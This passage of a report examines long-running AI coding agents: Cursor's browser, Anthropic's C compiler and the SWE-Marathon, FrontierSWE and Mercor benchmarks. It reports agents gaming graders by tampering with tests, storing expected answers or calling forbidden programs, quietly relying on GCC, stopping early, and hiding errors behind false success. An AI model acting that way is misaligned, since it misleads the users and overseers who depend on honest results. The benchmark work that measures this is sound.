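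Lin mostly blames the instructions, which never specified what the agents had to write themselves. Naming the forbidden libraries in a later run solved the problem. Other gaps in the instructions caused similar problems. Agents told to implement the web's specifications spent their time on features that few pages use, and they neglected speed until Lin explicitly asked for it and enforced time limits. The structure they chose for an early version without JavaScript was unsuitable for a full browser.

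A screenshot also can't show whether a browser follows web standards. polyglotfacto, a contributor to Servo, found a mistake in the part of FastRender that decides when to redraw a page. Under the HTML standard, redrawing is a task like any other, and after each task the browser must run any small jobs that the page's scripts have queued. The agents' code didn't treat redrawing as a task, and its comments presented this as the standard's rule. A simple page could still look perfect, but one with complicated animations might run its steps in the wrong order. polyglotfacto argues that a judge agent can't replace a human expert who is responsible for part of the code and reviews changes to it.

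### Sixteen agents and a C compiler

Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, published by Anthropic in February 2026, describes the company's experiment with sixteen agents running Claude Opus 4.6. They wrote 100,000 lines of Rust in two weeks, over nearly 2,000 sessions. The experiment cost just under $20,000, or about $10 per session. The agents had no internet access and could use only Rust's standard library. Carlini had given earlier models the same task, and Opus 4.5 had produced a compiler that passed large test suites but couldn't compile any large real program. The benchmark SWE-Marathon includes a compiler task for agents that work alone.

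Carlini ran each agent in an endless version of the Ralph loop, although one agent accidentally stopped its own loop by shutting down the program running it. There were no planners and no judge. An agent claimed a task by adding a text file with the task's name to a shared folder. If two agents tried to claim the same task, Git forced the second to pick another.

These locks worked much better than Cursor's. Cursor's agents all had to take the same lock to use the shared file, but Carlini's had a separate lock for each task, so an agent that found one task taken could move on to another without waiting. Carlini also ran only 16 agents, and at first they had hundreds of separate failing tests to choose from.

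The agents got stuck on compiling the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. This was one enormous task, so all sixteen agents ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's fixes, which made them no more useful than a single agent.

Carlini's solution relied on GCC, an established compiler that handles the kernel correctly. A new test program compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC and a random selection with Claude's compiler. If the resulting kernel worked, Claude's compiler had handled the selected files correctly. If it failed, the agent could switch some of them back to GCC and try again. If one of 2,800 files triggers a fault, halving the number of candidates each time finds it in about 12 builds. Because the selections were random, the agents found different bugs and could work in parallel again. Some pairs of files worked separately but failed together,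 and finding those took another round of searching.

Carlini spent most of his effort on the tests and the environment in which agents ran them. The tests had to be nearly perfect, because Claude would otherwise solve the wrong problem. They also had to print very little, to save space in the context window. Claude can't tell how much time has passed and would spend hours running tests, so Carlini added an option to run only 1% or 10% of them. Each agent ran the same sample every time, so it could detect when it had broken something. The samples differed between agents, so together they covered every test.

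Towards the end of the project, agents frequently broke existing features when they added new ones. A compiler is prone to this because its parts depend closely on each other. A change to how it stores variables, for instance, can fix one program and break another. Carlini set up automatic tests and stricter rules to stop new commits from breaking old code, which is the opposite of Cursor's policy. New features and fixes still frequently broke working features when Carlini tried hard to remove the compiler's remaining limitations. Carlini concluded that the compiler had nearly reached the limits of what Opus 4.6 could do.

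### What the compiler's tests missed

The finished compiler passed 99% of the tests in most of the suites Carlini tried, including one GCC's developers use to find faults in GCC. It could build a working Linux kernel for three processor families, as well as the databases SQLite, PostgreSQL and Redis, the video program FFmpeg and the game *Doom*.

Claude's compiler also relied on GCC in two places. A PC's processor starts up in an old 16-bit mode, and Linux allows only 32 kilobytes for the code that runs in it. Claude's compiler produced over 60 kilobytes, so it called GCC for that part instead, which Carlini describes as cheating. A test that checks only whether Linux starts would not reveal this. The compiler's own assembler and linker, which turn its output into a finished program, were still unreliable, and Carlini used GCC's for the demonstration.

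Outsiders soon found other kinds of faults. *CCC vs GCC* (2026), by an independent tester, recounts that the example in the project's instructions, a program that prints "Hello world", failed on fresh installations of two common versions of Linux because the compiler looked for some standard files in the wrong folders. Presumably the agents' machines had those files where the compiler expected them.

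When the tester then tried to build the kernel, all 2,844 C files compiled without an error, but the linker reported more than 40,000 errors and produced no kernel. Carlini did get a kernel that starts, so the failure may be due to the tester's version or setup. The tester also found that the compiler accepts the usual optimization settings but ignores them, producing identical files whichever setting the user chooses.

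When compiled with Claude's compiler, SQLite answered every query in the test correctly but took 2 hours and 6 minutes, compared with 10 seconds when compiled with GCC without optimization. A single query accounts for 98% of that time, and the others together took roughly ten times as long as with GCC. The tester's explanation, inefficient code repeated over a billion steps, can't fully explain the slowdown, because GCC's version answered the same query in 0.047 seconds, far too short for a billion steps. The version built with Claude's compiler must have done much more work, perhaps because a fault in the compiled code made it use a poor search method. Tests that only compare a program's answers would not detect such a fault.

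The two-hour figure isn't typical. In *Benchmarking Claude C Compiler*, Gnanasekaran found that a smaller program compiled with Claude's compiler ran 2.76 times slower than when compiled by GCC with optimization, and 12% faster than when compiled by GCC without it.

In *The Claude C Compiler*, Lattner (2026) reviews the compiler's code and history. Chris Lattner created LLVM, one of the most widely used systems for building compilers. He calls the compiler a real milestone and compares it to the early work of a strong team of undergraduates. The agents kept a sensible structure across the whole program, but it was a textbook structure with nothing new. Lattner thinks they effectively translated large parts of LLVM and GCC into Rust from what the model had learned in training. Some design choices seemed to serve the tests instead of solving the general problem. He expects the compiler to do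 poorly on programs unlike those in its test suite, and thinks its reported bugs support this.

### Judging the two results

A compiler is unusually easy to check. If a valid C program prints 42 when compiled with GCC and 41 when compiled with Claude's compiler, the fault is almost certainly in Claude's compiler. An agent can make thousands of such comparisons without asking anyone.

A browser has no equally exact reference for most pages. Cursor's agents had copies of the web's specifications and could compare screenshots with a correct image, but a slight difference from the image may not matter, and a match doesn't show that the page responds to clicks. The web does have large conformance suites, which test whether a browser follows the standards. Willison had predicted that these suites would make it much easier for AI to build a browser, but Lin reports no score on any of them in either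 post. Cursor offered a screenshot, a video and figures for the project's size.

Those figures are a poor substitute. Lin counted over a million lines, Willison about 1.6 million and Truell over three million, perhaps because they counted different versions or folders. The totals include code that the program never runs, such as the JavaScript engine that an agent had switched off. They also include duplicates. One reader found the options for vertical alignment defined twice in different files. Carlini saw agents write the same function repeatedly and assigned one agent to merge the copies, which improves a program but lowers its line count.

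Commit counts have the same weakness. If one agent commits a typo and another corrects it, the count rises by two but the browser is no better. Cursor's system made about 1,000 commits an hour at its peak, and the project had nearly 30,000 by late January.

Software Improvement Group's *We analyzed the code of Cursor’s AI-built browser FastRender* (2026) estimates that people would need about 110 person-years to write as much code. The estimate is based on the amount of code, so it has the same problems as a line count. The firm, which sells the analysis tool it used, also gave the code 1.3 out of 5 for maintainability, which places it among the worst 5% of the systems the firm sees. It expects a typical change to take about four times as long as in a codebase that scores 4, so the three million lines would be partly an obstacle for anyone who wanted to finish the browser.

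Cursor's agents were also building a spreadsheet program. In pavlov's thread, a reader who tried it found about 700,000 lines of code, apparently including a complete version of Excel's macro language. The interface gave access to almost none of this, and cells reverted to their old values as the reader typed. Another reader counted 160,469 runs of the project's automatic checks, of which 247 had succeeded. Most of the others failed because the account had reached its spending limit, and the agents kept working without the checks.

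The best evidence against counting lines of code came from Cursor's critic, embedding-shapes. Willison (2026), in *One Human + One Agent = One Browser From Scratch*, reports that embedding-shapes spent three days directing a single Codex agent to build another browser. It displayed pages with HTML and CSS, used no outside Rust libraries, and had 20,000 lines, about an eightieth of Willison's figure for FastRender. The comparison isn't entirely fair, since a person was steering the agent and Cursor was attempting a much more complete browser. But the smaller browser matched much of what FastRender could visibly do at the time. Willison had thought FastRender was the first real example of thousands of agents achieving something that couldn't be done another way, but after trying the smaller browser, Willison wrote in a discussion with Imustaskforhelp that they were still waiting for concrete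 evidence that swarms of agents are worthwhile. The operating system that more than 1,000 agents built for Anthropic in November 2026 is a stronger candidate for such evidence.

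## SWE-Marathon: why runs of two to ten hours fail

The builds by Cursor, Anthropic and OpenAI are too few to show how often long runs fail. To measure that, researchers need many agents to attempt the same tasks under the same grader. SWE-Marathon, a benchmark released in June 2026, does this with whole software projects. Its lead author works at Abundant, a company that builds training environments for AI labs.

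### Twenty large tasks

*SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) collects 20 tasks that would each take a human expert an estimated 40 to 400 hours. The agent gets 2 to 10 hours, depending on the task, and is not told the time limit. Half of the tasks are new projects. The others start from a program in another language, unfinished code, or something the agent has to make faster or better.

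| Kind of work | Tasks |
|---|---|
| New program (10) | Versions of Slack, Excel, Mastodon, Stripe and Amazon's S3 file storage; a C compiler; a Java language server, which gives code editors information about Java programs; a decompressor; a framework for testing text-search models; a replacement for the web framework Next.js |
| Port to another language or framework (4) | The server-management system Kubernetes; a tool for drawing networks; a blog; a robot-control model |
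| Extension of unfinished code (1) | A WebAssembly interpreter |
| Optimization, training or search (5) | Fast code for a graphics processor; fast code for a simulated processor; a compact language model; further training of a small language model; matching of protein networks |

Even the new projects imitate existing software or implement a published standard. The agent has to write all the code, but it has to guess much less about what the program should do than the clinic's agent did. The graders depend on these references, for instance when they compare the agent's C compiler with GCC and its Java language server with an established one.

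A run passes only if it meets every requirement. The Kubernetes port, for example, must pass all of its roughly 3,600 tests. A compiler that passed 99% of its tests, as Carlini's did on most suites, would fail about nine of SWE-Marathon's 896 test programs and score zero.

For three of the web applications, the grader also includes an agent that uses a browser. The agent tries to sign up, post a message or find a channel, and a separate judge scores the evidence it collects. One version of Slack passed all the checks on its server, but the browser agent found that users couldn't get past the registration window. The final score is the lower of the two results, so that program failed.

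Desai and colleagues also tested the tasks. The human-written solution had to pass, an agent that did nothing had to fail, and another agent searched for ways to cheat. They then read the records of a few trial runs to check that agents were failing because the work was hard, not because the instructions were unclear.

### The scores

The main experiment tested 13 pairs of model and harness. Six used a vendor's own harness, such as Claude Code or Codex. The other seven used Terminus 2, an open-source harness that works with any model, which makes it easier to compare the models themselves. Each pair attempted each task five times, for a total of 1,300 runs.

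No pair of model and coding agent exceeded 30% pass@1. In *SWE-Marathon*, a conference talk about the benchmark, Desai (2026) reported 26% for the best pair, Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code. GPT-5.5 in Codex scored 12%, at a much lower cost.

The results behind these averages vary widely by task. Claude Opus 4.7 failed all ten of its attempts to port the robot-control model and speed it up, while Gemini 3.1 Pro passed once and GPT-5.5 passed eight times. GPT-5.5's best run cut the robot-control model's response time from 66 to 6 milliseconds.

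The Chinese company Moonshot AI published newer scores in July 2026, when it launched its model Kimi K3. The launch post, *Kimi K3* (2026), gives 42% for Kimi K3, 40% for Claude Opus 4.8, 39% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 35% for Claude Fable 5. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger models, so the best score is probably higher now.

The July scores aren't directly comparable with the June ones. According to its model card, *Kimi K3*, Moonshot AI used the tasks as they stood on 9 July, before the final release of version 1.1. It also adjusted the speed targets and reference solutions of some tasks for a different graphics processor, but didn't change the correctness tests. Opus 4.8 in Claude Code scored 14 points higher than in Desai's talk, while GPT-5.5 scored only 2 points higher, so easier tasks alone are unlikely to explain the rise. A newer version of the harness or a higher effort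 setting could also have contributed.

Kimi K3's lead is too small to mean much. If Moonshot AI also ran each task five times, each score has a standard error of about five points. Moonshot AI also acknowledges that Fable 5 may have scored lower because some of its requests went to a fallback model on 35% of the tasks. The choice of tasks makes an even larger difference, since Mercor (2026) reports scores of up to 74% on an extension of business applications.

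### What went wrong in 526 runs

Desai and colleagues analysed 746 failed runs on ten of the tasks. They set aside 141 in which the environment crashed before the agent did anything, and 79 with too little evidence to judge. They had GPT-5.5 read the record of each run, choose a main cause from a list of 14, and flag other problems, such as wrong assumptions or weak testing. A fixed rule then sorted its answers into five categories.

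| Category | What happened | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implementation failure | The submitted code was wrong, incomplete or impossible to build | 219 | 41.6% |
| Timeout | Time ran out before the agent had made a clean submission | 165 | 31.4% |
| Reward hacking | The agent tried to game the grader | 81 | 15.4% |
| Premature termination | The agent chose to stop before the work was complete | 40 | 7.6% |
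| Poor self-verification | The agent's own checks were too weak to reveal the fault | 21 | 4.0% |

Many runs fit more than one category, so the rule gives priority to evidence of cheating, followed by poor self-verification, implementation failure, premature termination and timeout. If an agent writes half of the Java language server, spends an hour looking for the grader's expected answers, and then runs out of time, the run counts only as reward hacking.

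The order affects how to read the smaller numbers. An agent that stops early usually leaves incomplete code, so GPT-5.5 could reasonably have called such a run an implementation failure. The 40 premature terminations are therefore the runs in which stopping early was the main cause, and agents may have stopped early in many others.

GPT-5.5 also flagged weak validation in 524 of the 526 runs. Desai and colleagues infer that better testing could plausibly have exposed the faults before submission. But nearly every failed run contains a fault that the agent either missed or didn't fix, so the flag is almost equivalent to failure and does little to explain it. The share of successful runs with equally weak tests would be more informative, and the analysis doesn't include it because it covers only failures. If that share were also 95%, weak testing would hardly distinguish success from failure.

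The rule uses GPT-5.5's choice of main cause instead of this flag, which is why only 21 runs count as poor self-verification. If it used the flag, almost every run without evidence of cheating would be in that category.

No person or second model checked GPT-5.5's labels for agreement, and GPT-5.5 was one of the models under test. The 746 failures must also include some from outside the main experiment, which had only 650 runs (ten tasks × 13 pairs × five attempts).

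The analysis's biggest limitation for new projects is its choice of tasks. It leaves out all five product clones, the tasks most like the web applications that Anthropic and OpenAI built. Only two of its ten tasks are new programs, the C compiler and the Java language server, and the failures on those two look quite different from those on the other eight.

| Category | Compiler and language server (131 failures) | Other eight tasks (395 failures) |
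|---|---|---|
| Implementation failure | 15% | 50% |
| Timeout | 41% | 28% |
| Reward hacking | 34% | 9% |
| Premature termination | 8% | 7% |
| Poor self-verification | 2% | 5% |

The overall finding that faulty code is the most common cause of failure comes mainly from porting and optimization tasks. On the two tasks that involved writing new programs, agents more often ran out of time or tried to cheat. Two tasks are too few to show that new projects generally fail this way. Both also have large test suites based on an existing program's answers, and Desai and colleagues attribute much of the cheating on these tasks to parts of the grading system that agents discovered and probed.

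### Stopping too soon and checking the wrong things

In one attempt at the C compiler, Claude Opus 4.7 had 778 of the 780 visible tests passing near the end of its time. It submitted the program without fixing the two failures and scored zero. This counts as premature termination because the agent chose to stop before its time ran out.

The agent's tests had already found both faults, so better testing would not have changed its decision. Fixing the faults might not have been enough, because the grader adds more than a hundred programs that the agent never sees. The agent also could not tell how much time it had left. It should have kept working if it had an hour, but a risky change in the last two minutes could have broken something else.

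The same model failed for the opposite reason on the WebAssembly interpreter. WebAssembly is a compact code format that browsers can run quickly, and the task was to add instructions that process several numbers at once. The agent wrote its own test program, which reported 34,212 passes and no failures, and submitted the work with full confidence. Its program had reported more passes than the 31,767 cases in the official suite used for grading.

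But some of the official cases are invalid programs that the interpreter has to reject, and the agent's test program silently accepted them. More tests of the kinds the agent already had would never have revealed this. Meiklejohn's 154 tests had the same weakness.

Many implementation failures also don't show up in the tests the agent happens to run. While writing fast code for a graphics processor, MiniMax M2.7 misread the layout of one table of numbers. The program worked on the default example but crashed on others. The default example probably had two dimensions of the same size, so swapping them caused no error.

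Other implementation failures began when agents chose the wrong structure early and didn't have time to recover. This happened often on the blog port and the two tasks that required fast processor code. These three tasks account for 99 of the 219 implementation failures. Some of the agents might have started again if they'd had more time, so the categories don't fully separate faulty code from lack of time.

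Some agents were far from finished when time ran out. GLM 5.1 worked on the Java language server for its full three hours, but its program passed only 42.8% of the main comparisons, and several of the 12 required functions were almost entirely missing.

A long run can also be full of useful work. In the talk, Desai described an attempt by GLM-5.2 to rebuild Next.js that lasted more than nine hours and took 844 steps. The agent spent most of the early part reading and searching, and it passed none of 325 tests in its first full test run. It then worked through the main parts of the framework one by one, such as matching addresses to pages and storing results for reuse. A two-hour limit would have cut off most of that work.

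### Repetition, token use and summaries

The median run used 7.6 million tokens, and the largest used 877 million. The models wrote about 0.5% of the total, or roughly 150,000 tokens per run. The rest was input, mostly earlier parts of the prompt that the harness sent again.

Token use depends heavily on the harness. The median run with GPT-5.5 used 0.4 million tokens in Terminus 2 and 4.8 million in Codex. With Opus 4.7, it used 4.4 million in Terminus 2 and 21.9 million in Claude Code. Comparing two models' token use therefore makes little sense unless they run in the same harness.

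Runs that used more tokens didn't pass more often. Desai and colleagues ranked the runs on each task by token use and then combined the tasks. Runs in the lowest fifth for token use passed 11.3% of the time, and those in the highest fifth passed 8.3%. On the robot-control port, failed runs used about four times as many tokens as successful ones, but on the protein networks the two groups used nearly the same number.

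Ranking the runs within each task keeps hard tasks from distorting the comparison, but differences between models and harnesses can still distort it. A weak model in a harness that uses many tokens would produce the same pattern. High token use may also be a result of failure rather than its cause. An agent that finds the right approach early finishes with few tokens, while one that is stuck keeps using them until it gives up or runs out of time.

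Compaction poses a similar problem. Terminus 2 summarized its earlier work in 71 graded runs, and none of them passed, compared with 8.9% of the runs without a summary. At that rate, about six of the 71 should have passed, and the chance of none passing would be around 0.1%.

But that doesn't show that the summaries caused the failures. Terminus 2 summarizes a run only when the model's context window is filling up, and a run that gets that far is often already going badly. Three of the seven models in this harness had windows of about 200,000 to 260,000 tokens, while the others had a million. The models with smaller windows would need summaries sooner, and they may also have been worse at the tasks. A fair test would take runs at the same point, continue half from a summary and half from the full record, and compare the results.

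Repeated tool calls are a clearer warning sign. Some agents made an identical call many times in a row, in one case 877 times. In Claude Code, the pass rate fell from 41.9% among runs with the shortest streaks of identical calls to 3.2% among those with the longest. The pass rate also fell steadily with longer streaks in Kimi's and Google's harnesses, but not in the other two.

An agent may repeat a command because it is stuck, or because it is waiting for a slow program to finish. Blocking the repeated commands could save money without making more runs succeed. Streaks of repeated commands would still be useful to someone supervising overnight runs, because a simple script can detect them in the log without evaluating the code.

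Repeated calls that aren't consecutive are harder to interpret, because some are sensible, such as running the same tests after each edit. In Terminus 2, 32% of tool calls repeated an earlier call from the same run, compared with 4% in Claude Code. Desai and colleagues separately counted stricter kinds of waste, including rereading a file and making edits that changed nothing. These made up 6% to 18% of tool calls in each harness.

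Terminus 2 also produced about three quarters of the timeouts that the researchers examined for this comparison. They suggest that repetition is part of the reason, and it may be, but Terminus 2 was the harness for seven of the 13 pairs, so it would have produced many of the timeouts even without repetition.

### Attempts to cheat the grader

Desai and colleagues checked all 1,300 runs of the main experiment for reward hacking. A judge model read what each agent had done and gave the run a suspicion score between 0 and 1. A score of at least 0.3 meant the agent had tried something resembling a shortcut, such as searching for the solution. A score of at least 0.85 meant the submitted program contained code meant to bypass the grader.

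By this measure, agents attempted a shortcut in 13.8% of runs and submitted one in 10.2%. None of the 132 submitted shortcuts earned a passing score. Some agents tampered with the tests, some stored expected answers, and others passed the work to a prohibited existing program. The last method can produce perfect output, so the graders also have to check how a program gets its results.

GPT-5.5 submitted a shortcut in 26% of its runs and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 22%, compared with 1% for Opus 4.8 and 0.5% for Opus 4.7. GPT-5.5 submitted a shortcut in 52 of the 57 runs in which it attempted one, while the two Claude models did so in only two of 19.

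Shortcuts are tempting because they take less work. On the same task, an attempt to cheat used 5% to 45% of the tokens that honest work required. Some agents cheated after deciding that they couldn't do the job. In one run on the Kubernetes port, Gemini 3.1 Pro decided this after about 25 steps. In a run on the C compiler, GPT-5.5 worked for more than 500 steps before it gave up on part of the language and started producing the answers that the visible tests expected. A supervisor who checked only the first hour of that run might not have noticed anything wrong.

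No shortcut that the judge recognized earned a passing score, but a shortcut that passed the grader and that the judge missed would count as an honest success. The audit also can't detect when an agent fits its code to the visible tests, which is the problem the benchmark SpecBench was designed to measure. SWE-Marathon therefore treats its rates as lower bounds.

These graders had far more protection against cheating than most users have. Before releasing the benchmark, the team found and closed 12 ways to cheat, and some graders watch which other programs the agent's software starts. If the clinic's agent wrote a test that always passed, the owner would have no comparable safeguard to expose it.

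### FrontierSWE and twenty-hour budgets

A longer limit might prevent some of the failures, since almost a third were timeouts. FrontierSWE, another benchmark of very long tasks, now gives agents up to 20 hours. Epoch AI's *FrontierSWE (v2)* describes the version released in September 2026, in which each model attempts each of the 34 tasks five times. Some tasks are software projects, such as rewriting Git in another language. Others are closer to research, such as training a weather-forecasting model or decoding speech from recordings of brain activity.

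FrontierSWE scores each run from 0 to 100%, so unlike SWE-Marathon it gives credit for partial progress. A model's main result is its average score over all runs. Every model runs at its highest effort setting in the same minimal harness. This makes the comparison fairer, but the results may not show how well the models work in the harnesses people normally use.

The scores Moonshot AI published in July come from the previous version. They are "dominance scores", which appear to measure how a model performs relative to others, so a score of 80 doesn't mean the model solved 80% of the tasks. They still show how much a model's rank can depend on the benchmark.

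| Model | SWE-Marathon, July 2026 | FrontierSWE, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 42 | 81.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 40 | 66.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 39 | 71.3 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 35 | 86.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 14 | 64.9 |
| GLM-5.2 | 13 | 67.3 |

GLM-5.2 scored slightly higher than Opus 4.8 on FrontierSWE, but Opus 4.8 scored three times as high on SWE-Marathon. One possible reason is that GLM-5.2 made good progress on many tasks but seldom met every requirement. The tasks and harnesses also differed, so the scoring method may explain only part of the gap. Fable 5 led on FrontierSWE but came fourth on SWE-Marathon, where a fallback model handled some of its requests.

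A longer limit helps only if the agent is still making progress when the shorter limit runs out. It would probably have helped an agent that was fixing one part of Next.js after another, but not one that was repeating the same command hundreds of times.

Agents can also plan better if they know their time limit. The first version of FrontierSWE told them the limit, but SWE-Marathon does not. An agent that knows it has 20 hours can set aside the last two for testing, or decide early that it has time to replace a bad design.

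## Twelve business applications built from an empty workspace

SWE-Marathon's failure analysis left out its product clones. Mercor, a company that supplies human experts to train and test AI models, studied that kind of task in August 2026. In *SWE-Marathon-Ext*, Chauhan, Varia and colleagues (2026) had eight models build their own versions of well-known business software, starting from an empty workspace.

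Mercor has a commercial interest in such evaluations. Weinberg and Hornstein report in *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show* that about 91% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from companies that make AI models. Its top customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which all have models in the study. A benchmark that the best models still fail also helps Mercor sell the expertise that might improve them. Mercor now offers evaluations to other businesses too, according to PYMNTS's *Mercor Raises $750 Million for AI Training Platform* (2026).

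The twelve tasks cover eleven products, including Calendly (for booking meetings), Shopify (online shops), HubSpot (sales and customer records), Notion (notes and databases) and Figma (design). Two of the tasks cover Rippling, which companies use to manage staff. Each specification describes in detail the requests that the server must accept, but leaves the architecture to the agent. It also includes one deliberately hard requirement central to the product. For Calendly, the application must find free slots correctly across time zones without double-booking any.

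Each model attempted each task three times in the Terminus harness, for 288 runs in total. Half of a run's score comes from hidden tests, between 39 and 187 per task, which send requests to the finished server. The other half comes from an agent that opens the application in a browser and tries to use it. Before accepting a task, Mercor's experts ran both graders three times on a reference solution, which had to score 100% every time. This catches impossible tests, but it doesn't show that the browser agent can navigate every sensible interface.

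### What a score of 74% means

| Model | Overall | Server tests | Browser checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 74% | 71% | 78% |
| GPT-5.5 | 73% | 78% | 67% |
| Grok 4.5 | 67% | 70% | 65% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 65% | 71% | 59% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 42% | 43% | 41% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 34% | 40% | 29% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 28% | 39% | 17% |
| GLM-5.2 | 27% | 33% | 20% |

Each of these figures is the average share of checks passed, so 74% doesn't mean that three quarters of the applications worked. Chauhan and colleagues don't report how many of the 288 builds passed every check, and the number could be close to zero.

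*ViBench 2.0* (Catasta, 2026), a benchmark from Replit, whose customers build software by describing it to an agent, tested nine models on 17 web products. The three strongest models passed up to 98% of the test plans but delivered a fully working product in at most 65% of builds. Each product has about 32 test plans, so a few scattered failures are enough to keep many builds from fully working.

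### Login pages and core logic

Across all models and tasks, the builds passed 79% of authentication tests, which cover signing up and logging in. They passed 63% of tests on rejecting invalid input, 53% on creating and editing ordinary records, 50% on simultaneous requests, 43% on time logic and 32% on the interface. Chauhan and colleagues conclude that models build standard features reliably and struggle with the logic specific to each product. Their figures only partly support this, because the pass rate for ordinary records was barely higher than for simultaneous requests.

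The contrast looks sharper within individual products. Calendly clones passed 84% of their best group of tests and 33% of their worst, which covered scheduling. Shopify clones passed 72% of their best group and 8% of their worst, which covered simultaneous checkouts.

Choosing the best and worst groups of tests after seeing the results enlarges the gap between them. If a product had five equally hard groups, and the measured pass rate for each had a standard error of eight points, the best and worst would still differ by about 19 points on average by chance. That is more than the 14-point gap for Tableau, a program for making charts, but much less than the gaps of 51 points for Calendly and 64 for Shopify.

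Some products may also have done worst on their interface rather than their core logic. HubSpot and Zapier, a service that automates tasks across other programs, both scored 0% in their worst groups, and Notion scored 2%. A separate breakdown by category gives the same three scores for interface tests.

### Selling the last item twice

The failures on simultaneous requests are easiest to see in an online shop. Suppose Ana and Ben both click "buy" when only one lamp is left.

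1. Ana's request reads the stock, which is one.
2. Ben's request reads the stock, which is still one.
3. Ana's request creates an order and sets the stock to zero.
4. Ben's request creates an order and sets the stock to zero.

Both buyers receive a confirmation. The stock figure looks normal afterwards, so the shop may not notice the error until someone tries to pack the second lamp.

The usual remedy is a transaction, a group of database operations that either all take effect or all fail. Ana's request starts a transaction and locks the lamp's record before reading the stock. Ben's request waits until Ana's has created the order, set the stock to zero and released the lock. It then reads a stock of zero, and the application rejects his order. Without the lock, the default settings of many databases would let both requests read a stock of one, even inside transactions.

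In 22 of the 24 runs on the Shopify task, the shop oversold its last item, so at least six of the eight models made this mistake in all three of their runs. The two successes are 8% of the runs, which matches Shopify's score for its worst group, so that score may come from this test alone. A shop whose checkout didn't work at all would presumably fail the test too.

The Calendly clones let two people book the same slot in 16 of 24 runs. The Figma clones had similar failures in only 4 of 24, because their users seldom compete for the same thing.

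A related fault can occur with only one buyer. If Ana's phone loses its connection just after she pays, the shop's page may send the request again and charge her twice. To prevent this, the page can attach a unique label to each purchase. If the server receives the same label again, it returns the original result without creating another order. This matters especially for Zapier, which has to run each automated job once even if something interrupts it.

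Tests that perform one action at a time miss both faults, and telling an agent to write more tests may not help much. *ConCovUp* (2026) found in experiments that general coding agents were weak at writing tests for simultaneous operations unless they had tools designed for it.

### Missing hours and invalid dates

Chauhan and colleagues examined three kinds of fault most closely. The builds failed 57% of the tests of time logic, 50% of those involving simultaneous or repeated requests, and 37% of those involving invalid or forbidden requests.

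One test of the Calendly clones covers the night when clocks go forward. In New York they jump from 2:00 to 3:00, so 2:30 doesn't exist. In 18 of 24 runs the program offered a slot in the missing hour, because it worked from local clock times without consulting a database of time zones. The same shortcut can also cause errors during office hours. New York is usually five hours behind London but only four for two or three weeks each March, so a program that always assumes five will schedule some meetings at the wrong time.

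Zendesk, which handles customer support, has to calculate reply deadlines in working hours. If an office works from nine to five on weekdays and promises a reply within four working hours, a request that arrives at 4 p.m. on Friday is due at noon on Monday. The Zendesk clones had time-related faults in 15 of 24 runs.

In the Rippling tasks, employees earn leave at a rate that depends on how long they have worked for the company. In 17 of 24 runs, the code had small errors at the point where the rate changes. These errors gave employees the wrong balance, which made later tests fail, so the number of failed tests is higher than the number of separate mistakes.

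Invalid input caused problems in nearly every product. A server should respond to a bad request with a code that identifies the problem, such as 404 for a record that doesn't exist or 409 for a conflict. Weak builds returned 200, which means success, or 500, which means the server itself failed. In 23 of 24 runs, the Notion clone accepted a malformed date or an invalid choice from a list. If a project tracker stores "31 February" as a deadline, every later feature that sorts tasks or sends reminders must handle the invalid date.

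### Access to private workspaces

In 18 of 24 runs, the Figma clone let users into other accounts' private workspaces. Chauhan and colleagues group this failure with invalid input because in both cases the server accepts a request it should refuse. But exposing a company's confidential designs is far more serious than returning a wrong error code.

*Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (2026) points to a likely cause. When agents build whole applications, they also decide which parts of the program to trust, often without human review. For example, an agent might leave private workspaces off the list a user sees but never make the server check who is requesting them, so anyone who obtains a workspace's address can open it.

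### When the interface and the data disagree

On the HubSpot task, GPT-5.5 passed about 85% of the server tests but only about 14% of the browser checks. It had built much of the logic for contacts, deals and sales leads, but users couldn't reach it through the interface. With GPT-5.6 Sol, actions tended to look successful in the browser, but the server tests showed that the resulting change to the data was wrong, incomplete or missing.

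Averaging the two halves hides the difference. GPT-5.5's HubSpot results average about 50%, the same as a program in which half the features work completely and the other half don't exist. But the owner of GPT-5.5's program would have a nearly finished server and almost no usable product.

False success is probably more dangerous than a missing button, which users discover the first time they look for it. If a salesperson marks a deal as won and the page confirms it, people may not notice that the server saved nothing until the deal is missing from the monthly report. Anthropic's music program had similar stubs, such as a record button that lit up but captured no sound.

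The overall ranking can therefore mislead someone choosing a model. GPT-5.6 Sol came first because of its browser score, but it failed 215 of 720 server tests on time logic, simultaneous or repeated requests, and invalid or forbidden input. GPT-5.5 failed 138 of them. A shop owner might reasonably prefer GPT-5.5 and have someone repair the interface.

### Nine patterns from Columbia

DAPLab, a research group at Columbia University, studied similar failures that occur when people build applications step by step with an agent. Its researchers built more than 15 applications with five tools, as they were in November 2025, and sorted the hundreds of failures they recorded into nine patterns.

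| Pattern | Example |
|---|---|
| Layout that doesn't match the request | A calendar lists its days in one vertical line instead of a grid |
| Inconsistent state on the page | Dragging a task down a to-do list leaves the list in the wrong order |
| Wrong business rules | A discount meant for the whole order applies only to expensive items |
| Database errors | An update looks up a ticket by the wrong one of its two identifiers |
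| Broken links to outside services | A journal app uses a placeholder instead of a real access key |
| Security holes | Ordinary users receive answers drawn from a private admin codebase |
| Repeated code | Two functions each contain their own copy of the same setup code |
| Poor awareness of the codebase | The agent writes an algorithm that an existing library already provides |
| Hidden errors | The page stays on "Generating…" after the server has failed |

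In the discount example, code can run without errors and still charge the wrong price. The shop gives 10% off orders over $40. A customer who buys three $20 items should pay $54, but will pay $60 if the code applies the rule to each item separately.

The last pattern helps explain false success. Columbia DAPLab found that agents prioritized getting code to run over making it correct, and often suppressed errors instead of reporting them to the user. When the journal app's request for a summary failed, the app showed a stock sentence about having had a good day, which a user could easily mistake for a real summary.

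Mercor's tests can't detect repeated code or poor structure, because they check only how the program behaves. Columbia's list has no category for bugs involving simultaneous requests or time zones, which one person trying out an application in one place would rarely encounter. Columbia also doesn't report how often each pattern occurred, and a person could correct the agent as it worked, so the list doesn't show which failures would be most common in an overnight run.

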